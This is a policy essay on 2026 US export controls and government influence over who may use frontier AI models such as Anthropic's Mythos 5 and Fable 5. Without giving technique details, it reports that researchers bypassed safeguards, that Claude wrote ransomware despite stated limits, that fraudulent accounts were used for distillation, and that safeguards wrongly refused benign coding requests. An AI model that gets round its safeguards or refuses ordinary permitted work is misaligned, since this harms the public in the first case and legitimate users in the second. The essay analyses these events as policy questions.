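The first American attempt to put AI models themselves on the control list covered only their weights. Under the January 2025 rule, code 4E091 applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computer operations, including any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists the main exclusions as published weights and closed models trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight developers trained larger models, which makes sense because there is little point in restricting a closed model when an equally powerful one is free to download.

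Exporters of covered weights would have needed a licence for every country, and for most countries BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. When it issued the rule, BIS did not believe any existing model met the threshold. BIS dropped enforcement two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, so the weights control never took practical effect.

Even if fully enforced, the rule would have done little to restrict customers' access to Claude or ChatGPT. It was designed to stop people from obtaining copies of model weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive.

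### Is using a hosted model an export?

In October 2008, BIS received a letter asking whether the EAR apply to providing computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But a provider could still need a licence if it sent out controlled software or technical instructions, or if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

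Two further opinions extended this reasoning. According to the lawyer Clif Burns (2013), BIS accepted in 2011 that a cloud provider could employ foreign IT staff without deemed-export licences because the provider was not the exporter. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said that no software is exported when customers use a program online without downloading it, but that "there may be export of technology in this context". DeButts (2014), writing for a law firm's technology blog, considered that the third opinion completed BIS's explanation of how providers could serve foreign users without triggering the licensing rules.

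AI companies can reasonably rely on these opinions, but the services they describe differ from an AI model. The providers in the 2009 opinion rented out computing capacity and could not see what their customers ran. In the 2014 opinion, foreign users sent in their own data and got it back processed. When someone asks a model for a working exploit, the company's product writes something the user did not have before. BIS's remark about technology may well describe that answer better than its main conclusion does. A Just Security article argues that a frontier model's outputs can in some cases be controlled technology, and that each transaction should be judged separately. On that view, a recipe for a nerve agent could need a licence, while a summary of a contract from the same model would not.

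In June the Commerce Department went much further by treating access to a model as a release in itself, whatever the model was asked. Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two difficulties. Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The EAR's definition does list "models" as a form of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and surely did not refer to AI models like these. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with what these particular models could produce for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That reading would be easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with a licence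 requirement that covers every foreign person and every use.

BIS's November rule on rented chips regulates remote access indirectly, by requiring a licence for the hardware. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that the threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never been exported. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for the whole rule.

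### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS that authority outright. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish, alongside exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described the bill as only "House-passed" in late November, so it was not law as December began. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January.

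Mayer Brown and WilmerHale both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power today, and WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had lobbied for it. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and its power over remote access to controlled items would apply to a hosted model only if the model were a controlled item. No code on the list has covered model weights since November, so BIS would probably have to write a new entry or go back to sending letters.

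### What is peculiar to the United States

Much of the control list comes from international negotiation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states, maintains common lists of arms and dual-use items by consensus, and each state applies them through its own law. Its members added the intrusion-software entries in 2013. The European Union incorporates these lists into its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, which binds every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Those authorities can also inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because of its likely military or weapons use, much as the US does with is-informed letters. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Its nearest rule covers certain technical assistance to visitors who live outside the EU, whatever their nationality. It would not cover a Canadian living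 and working in Berlin, whereas US law treats a Canadian on a work visa in Boston as a foreign person.

### The firm's American staff and its Canadian analyst

Export controls put almost no limits on access for the security-testing firm's eleven American employees. They are US persons using a US service in the United States, so there is no export and they need no licence. No official checks their certificates or asks whether a clinic agreed to the test. The firm takes on export duties of its own only if it sends something controlled abroad, for example by e-mailing a method for building intrusion software to a bank's parent company in Germany.

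The Canadian analyst is a foreign person, but under the advisory opinions she can use a hosted model just as her colleagues can, and the AI company does not have to ask for her passport. If the model explains how to build intrusion software, that answer might count as a deemed export to Canada. Canada is the only country for which the relevant control-list entry requires no licence, so she could keep using the model. A colleague of another nationality might have to rely on the cybersecurity exception.

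An is-informed letter like the one in June requires the AI company to get a licence before she can use the model. Because the letter is addressed to the company, she depends on it to apply. If it does, she can't use the model while officials assess her résumé. BIS's average of 62 days is only a rough guide to the wait, since it covers goods of every kind. In the first half of 2025, chipmakers waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to industry figures in Transport Topics. If she became a permanent resident in the meantime, the company would no longer need a licence for her, even though her skills and clients would be the same.

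Individual licences would also be hard to manage at the scale of a popular AI service. If each of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces had sixteen foreign employees who needed a licence, BIS would receive 32,000 applications, more than it processed for the whole American economy in 2025. BIS could exempt groups instead, as the Commerce Department did in late June for the foreign staff of some Mythos customers, but it would then be deciding which organisations to trust, as the AI companies already do.

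## What happened when the US government intervened in companies' access decisions in 2026?

The White House reportedly objected to one of Anthropic's customer lists about six weeks before the Commerce Department turned to export law. By the autumn, federal officials had issued an executive order, sent Anthropic three letters, asked OpenAI to hold back a model and finished a review framework without publishing it. Some of the documents behind these events are public, but accounts of the rest come from reporters who saw a letter or from unnamed officials.

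| When in 2026 | What the government did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Objected to a larger Project Glasswing | Unnamed official |
| 2 June | Issued Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 12 June | Required licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter seen by reporters; Anthropic's statement |
| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations using Mythos 5 | Letter seen by reporters |
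| Late June | Asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group first | OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Letter seen by reporters; public statements from both sides |
| July | Began approving the companies' partner lists | Two unnamed people; the White House says it gives no approvals |
| August | Finished a framework for reviewing models | News reports; text still unpublished in mid-October |

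### The objection to a larger Glasswing

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that could already use Mythos Preview. Members of the administration told the company they disagreed, according to an anonymous official cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the concerns were about security and computing power. Anthropic declined to comment. Some reports, such as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), mention 120 companies, which is roughly the planned total.

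In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly opposed adding. The two sides may have settled the matter privately, since Anthropic says it had been working closely with officials on the coming executive order from about the time of the objection.

Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). When officials restrict a company they have recently fought with and don't say why, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is security or resentment. The earlier dispute doesn't show that officials acted in bad faith later.

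Lawyers doubted that the president could force companies to submit models for review. In *Kicking the Tires*, published in May, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three statutes he might use, none of them an export law, and quickly rejected two. They looked more closely at the third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government compel industry to supply what national defence needs, but concluded that it was a poor fit for making companies hand over models for inspection.

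Ball and Frazier instead recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models two or three weeks before general release, with companies taking part voluntarily. They thought companies would agree, partly because a voluntary system was the best way to avoid a compulsory one.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump also chose a voluntary system, but he hesitated over how long the government should have with a model before its release. In May he declined to sign a version that gave it 90 days. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes as the only substantive difference between the two versions.

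The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director relies on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold
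- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, and the public may have to wait longer. The order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. Under section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could complain but could not sue them under the order.

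The classified threshold makes outside checking difficult. A developer can ask about its own model, but its customers and competitors can't tell what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could widen or narrow its review without notice or consultation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on gaps, which could appear if major developers don't take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

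Ten days after the president disclaimed mandatory licensing in an order, his commerce secretary imposed a licence requirement on two models. The requirement was probably legally consistent with the order, because the disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. A company that read the order as a promise not to require licences would have been mistaken, though understandably.

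### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government acted within three days. Some law-firm notes confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, a different model that Anthropic had restricted in April. HSF Kramer, for instance, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, which would mean that the government waited two months to act.

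Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report reached the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed official told reporters that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

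Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. In it, he told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to Bloomberg's account of a copy, carried by News Times (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, so Anthropic is not the only source for the directive.

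Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, the rule on diversion to military intelligence and the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify a requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls his use of the diversion rule odd because he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It adds that Anthropic might have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software.

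Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read the statute, applies before the government identifies an emerging technology.

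Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a budget hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS notify a company directly. The members' question about the emerging-technology power is harder to dismiss. Ordinary licence applications often go to several departments, so a single chip shipment can be reviewed by more of the government than this order was.

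### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but its note is muddled about the models, so that figure may be unreliable. By midnight Anthropic had turned off both models for every customer. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which would make a narrower shutdown easier in future.

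A company's servers are a chokepoint for the models it hosts, as Anthropic showed by cutting off access worldwide in one evening. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number, which is too strong a claim for hosted models. But Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality at the servers, so shutting everyone out was much easier than doing only what the order required.

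Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic argued that probably no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling products over narrow failures would, if done consistently, stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having such power, but wanted it to rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

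Anthropic's later tests supported its account. Several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts".

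Officials were apparently worried that more serious bypasses would follow. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced them that these were close, and Fable used the same model as Mythos 5, with safeguards. Showing that the first bypass was minor doesn't fully answer that concern, because even a minor bypass may show that the safeguards are weak. But the concern is a prediction, and Lutnick gave no evidence for it in his letter.

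Security teams lost a tool they were already using. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". One customer with employees in Canada went to court.

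### The list attached to the letter of 26 June

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations "identified in Annex A", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, remained under export controls.

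The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The day after the letter, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) still reported that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Anthropic said the companies operated and defended critical infrastructure, but that description is not a rule an applicant could use to tell whether it qualifies.

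If the hypothetical security-testing firm was on the exemption list, all twelve of its people could use Mythos 5, including the Canadian analyst. If it wasn't, she still needed a licence, but her eleven American colleagues did not, because the controls had never applied to them. However, Anthropic told Axios that it was restoring access for "the approved set of providers", so the Americans would probably have had to wait too. A list of exemptions for foreigners had come to determine which Americans got access, although export law gives the government almost no say over Americans in such a case.

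### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls four days later. According to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

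The directive had covered two products, but to get it withdrawn, Anthropic accepted obligations concerning models it hadn't yet built.

Anthropic's own list is longer and more specific:

- **Early access:** for models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
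- **Information:** Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- **Research:** it will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards:** it will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

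Anthropic presents these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. It is therefore hard to say how much of this Anthropic would have offered without the directive. The company also had commercial reasons to resolve the dispute. Bove notes that it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult if investors thought the government might switch off its main product.

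Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Its drawback is that it stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker. But this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, and officials may have seen evidence that the company did not discuss.

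The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on added capability. A scale like this would have given officials and Anthropic specific criteria to discuss in June, although the companies writing it have an interest in where its thresholds are set.

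Some organisations that previously had Mythos 5 did not regain access immediately. Although no licence requirement remained, Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave the government a similar say over its next launch, without a public directive like the one Anthropic received. In late June it previewed GPT-5.6 to officials and, at their request, released it first to a few trusted partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards broader availability within weeks. Its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, said the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal, and Axios reports that OpenAI said the government reviews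 were not sustainable.

OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" could mean that OpenAI chose its partners and sent officials the names for information, which would give the government oversight of a company's decision. It could also mean that officials could remove names, in which case the government would make part of the decision itself.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises a July report by the American broadcaster CNBC, which cited two unnamed people. According to the summary, the government would now have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for information about software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models.

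A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be literally true, because approving a model's recipients differs from approving its release. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the administration's earlier language. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

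CNBC's report is plausible, given that the government had already attached one list of recipients to a letter and that the executive order invites companies to choose partners with officials. But the claim about Gold Eagle choosing customers comes from a single anonymous source. The order assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and distribute patches, and does not mention it choosing customers.

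### The framework that officials did not publish

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly final but that basic questions were unsettled, such as how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether taking part was really optional. Officials met large technology companies at the White House on 4 August and finished the framework that month. They had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

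Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. One practical reason to treat open-weight models differently is that a developer who lets anyone download a model has no customer list for officials to check. But officials could still review such a model before release, and this review arguably matters more than it does for a hosted model, because a developer can quickly switch off a hosted model but nobody can recall weights after release. If the exemption is as broad as reported, the framework would leave an open model unexamined even if it were as capable as a hosted model that the framework would examine.

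Open-source developers also had little opportunity to comment. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they had largely been left out of the preview given to companies. The large companies had read the rules, while a small developer, even one the exemption would benefit, had to rely on press reports to find out whether the rules applied to it. In September a coalition from left and right called for the rules to be published.

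Customers were also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Daybreak has a public application form, but the government's list had no comparable public procedure for joining.

The framework had still not been published by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

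The latest steps concern safety controls inside the companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of a voluntary accord from September and set dates for hiring external auditors and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones concerned how anyone becomes a trusted partner. Meanwhile, the government and Anthropic jointly review applications for Specialized Access as part of the company's ordinary procedures.

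### What was new about these interventions

BIS had sent private letters to single companies before, including Nvidia in 2025, about where they could ship products. In 2026 the government began to influence which organisations, in the US as well as abroad, could use a service. It first sent a formal letter under export law, and within weeks it got a similar result from OpenAI with a request instead.

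An applicant for an ordinary licence receives a decision, with reasons if officials deny the application. An organisation left off a jointly chosen partner list receives nothing like that. It might have failed the company's check or the government's, or nobody may have considered it. The company and officials can each attribute the omission to the other, and the organisation has no document to check either claim against.

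The government's power to reimpose controls makes it doubtful that the framework is voluntary. HSF Kramer, which advises companies on these rules, concludes that the threat of sudden export controls creates significant risk for any developer that stays out of the framework. Three days after the directive, the newsletter Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that developers now needed government permission to release a frontier model. That overstates the legal position, but a cautious company that had watched a competitor lose two products in an evening would probably act as if it needed permission.

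### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to act quickly. Fable was already widely available to the public, so if its safeguards were about to fail, each day of delay would have given attackers more time with the model. Writing a published rule can take many months. Anthropic could also restore access quickly if officials turned out to be wrong, whereas nobody could undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Senior officials plainly thought the stakes were very high. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

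Officials may also have lacked a better tool. Just Security criticises the directive for leaving the public uninformed, but concedes that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department might have been able to issue only one-off private orders. Congress had not given the department a procedure designed for withdrawing a dangerous model, so it used the closest power it had.

There are reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing a working bypass would help people misuse the model, and publishing the NSA's test questions would let developers train models to stay just under the threshold. A list of every organisation with access to Mythos might also help thieves choose targets.

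Critics complain mostly about unpredictability. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He had thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also contrasted the government's treatment of Fable with its willingness to let advanced chips go to China. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" over software their countries relied on, and that the EU needed its own AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, worried in July that the United States would lose the AI race if its own rules slowed it down while Chinese developers were catching up.

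The emergency argument is strongest for the first few days of the directive. It is much weaker for a framework that officials had two months to design and still hadn't published two months after finishing it. The secrecy argument justifies withholding the details of a bypass, the classified test and perhaps the names of some recipients, but not the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An attacker would learn little from a rule that, say, a water utility qualifies if it serves more than a certain number of people and has someone on call to install patches. If the criteria were public, the utility would at least know whether to apply, and to whom.

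## How well does each system sort dangerous users from legitimate ones?

An access system can admit a dangerous user or refuse a legitimate one. Stricter checks usually reduce the first error and increase the second. A company could keep out every dangerous user by refusing everybody, so the number it keeps out means little unless we also know how many legitimate users it refuses.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model, ten of them are malicious, and the company's check refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would refuse nine malicious applicants and about 500 legitimate ones, and admit one malicious applicant. About 95% of its decisions would be right, but more than 98% of the people it refused would be legitimate, because malicious applicants are so rare that even 5% of the legitimate ones far outnumber them.

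Whether this is a good result depends on what the one remaining attacker could do. A stricter check might catch all ten attackers but wrongly refuse 20% of legitimate people, turning away roughly 1,500 more of them to stop one more attacker. That could be worthwhile if that attacker would otherwise have shut down a hospital network, but less so if some of the 1,500 would have fixed the flaw he used.

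The example also assumes that everyone applies once. If an attacker applies ten times under different names, and the company has a separate 90% chance of catching him each time, he has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once.

Outsiders can't replace these numbers with real ones, because the companies don't publish their refusals and nobody knows how many attackers get in unnoticed. The public evidence consists of individual cases and a few estimates.

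### Fraudulent accounts

Some users come back under thousands of names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate when the owner of the original model agrees to it.

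The numbers were much larger by the autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that the problem is very hard to stop completely but slowing it is worth the effort, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

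Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as imitators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment. The totals include only what Anthropic detected, so they cannot show what share of fraudulent accounts it catches.

The campaigns targeted models on general sale, where opening an account is much easier than joining a vendor access programme. Anthropic says it has seen no such attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is some evidence that closer screening works, but copying a model takes a huge number of answers, which a small approved team would struggle to collect unnoticed. Someone who wants to break into one company might need only a few answers, so their misuse could be harder to detect.

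Safeguards seem to have made some difference too. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. From Anthropic's point of view, Fable's safeguards succeeded, but Zhipu could still use other models.

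Checks on applicants can also fail when the documents are genuine. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, one of whom used a victim's stolen access credential for about three weeks. The rightful owner could have passed any identity check. Another of the criminals claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A record of reporting flaws is reasonable evidence that an applicant can do security work, but his would have misled a reviewer about what else he did.

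### The people who reached Mythos Preview without applying

In April a small group in a private online forum reportedly got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it was restricting the model. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it.

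The evidence that this happened is fairly good. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group's account came with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but it does not appear to have published the outcome.

This group did not have to pass Anthropic's selection of Glasswing partners, so a more careful selection would not have kept the group out. In the invented example, they would be an eleventh attacker who never applied. The group seems to have done no damage.

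### Security workers and the safeguards that block them

Graham Helton, who writes about red-team work (attacking an organisation's systems, with permission, to test its defences), experienced both problems. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Claude's safeguards blocked his question about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, as a cybersecurity violation. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program, which approved him a few days later. The approval still ruled out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment, but he found that Claude would write it anyway.

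Approving Helton was probably right, since he appears to be the sort of user the programme was for, but approval removed more of the safeguards than Anthropic said it would. He also thought the verification was not very robust. This was one person's experience in April, before Anthropic divided the programme into tiers, and he does not say what evidence he had to supply.

Other defenders, interviewed for CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026), said the restrictions hindered defensive work without really preventing it. Eran Kinsbruner of Checkmarx, a software security firm, complained that he could scan files on his own machine but not code stored on services such as GitHub, where his customers keep thousands of projects. Cato Networks, a member of OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme, said it routinely used the models to look for flaws in its own code.

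These accounts come mostly from people who already had access, so they probably understate the harm to those who didn't. The clearest evidence of wrongful exclusion is still the companies' own admissions. Anthropic said it expected mistaken refusals, and OpenAI said it had removed approved users through its own fault.

### Chips that reached China despite the controls

Researchers have measured evasion of export controls much better for chips than for models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the chips smuggled to China through 2025 had the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

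Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, close to the low end of the range. The higher figures are uncertain because they allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number falls within the range.

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. The two medians can't show how fast smuggling grew, because they cover different periods and count different units. Both estimates imply that the known cases are probably only part of the total.

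China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods that pass through a third country, so the gap supports the other evidence of smuggling but doesn't prove the amount.

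Export controls that leak this much can still be useful, because they aim to limit China's total computing power and every chip stopped helps. Leaks in access to a model that writes exploits matter more, because one determined group with a working account may be enough to cause serious harm.

A foreign user can get access to a hosted model by faking their location or identity. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the fraudulent accounts got around this rule. If the June licence requirement had lasted, Anthropic would have had to enforce it with its own identity checks. An export control on a hosted model can therefore be only about as reliable as the company's ability to identify its users.

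### A rule about foreigners that removed everyone

In the invented example, Anthropic's shutdown in June would have cut off all ten attackers and all 9,990 legitimate applicants, although the directive restricted only foreigners. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of users. Woodward and Rogoyski add in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries got no warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

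One of the organisations affected was ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join Project Glasswing. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA learned that week that it could no longer have access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some existing members, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview.

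The government's order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the model. Anthropic may have read the order cautiously when dealing with ENISA, a foreign public body. But ENISA is clearly not a criminal group, and no check on its intended use of the model would plausibly have excluded it.

### Nationality and intent

The June directive restricted access by nationality, so it would not have stopped an American extortionist from using Mythos. Vendors that run access programmes at least try to identify such users by asking applicants what they intend to do.

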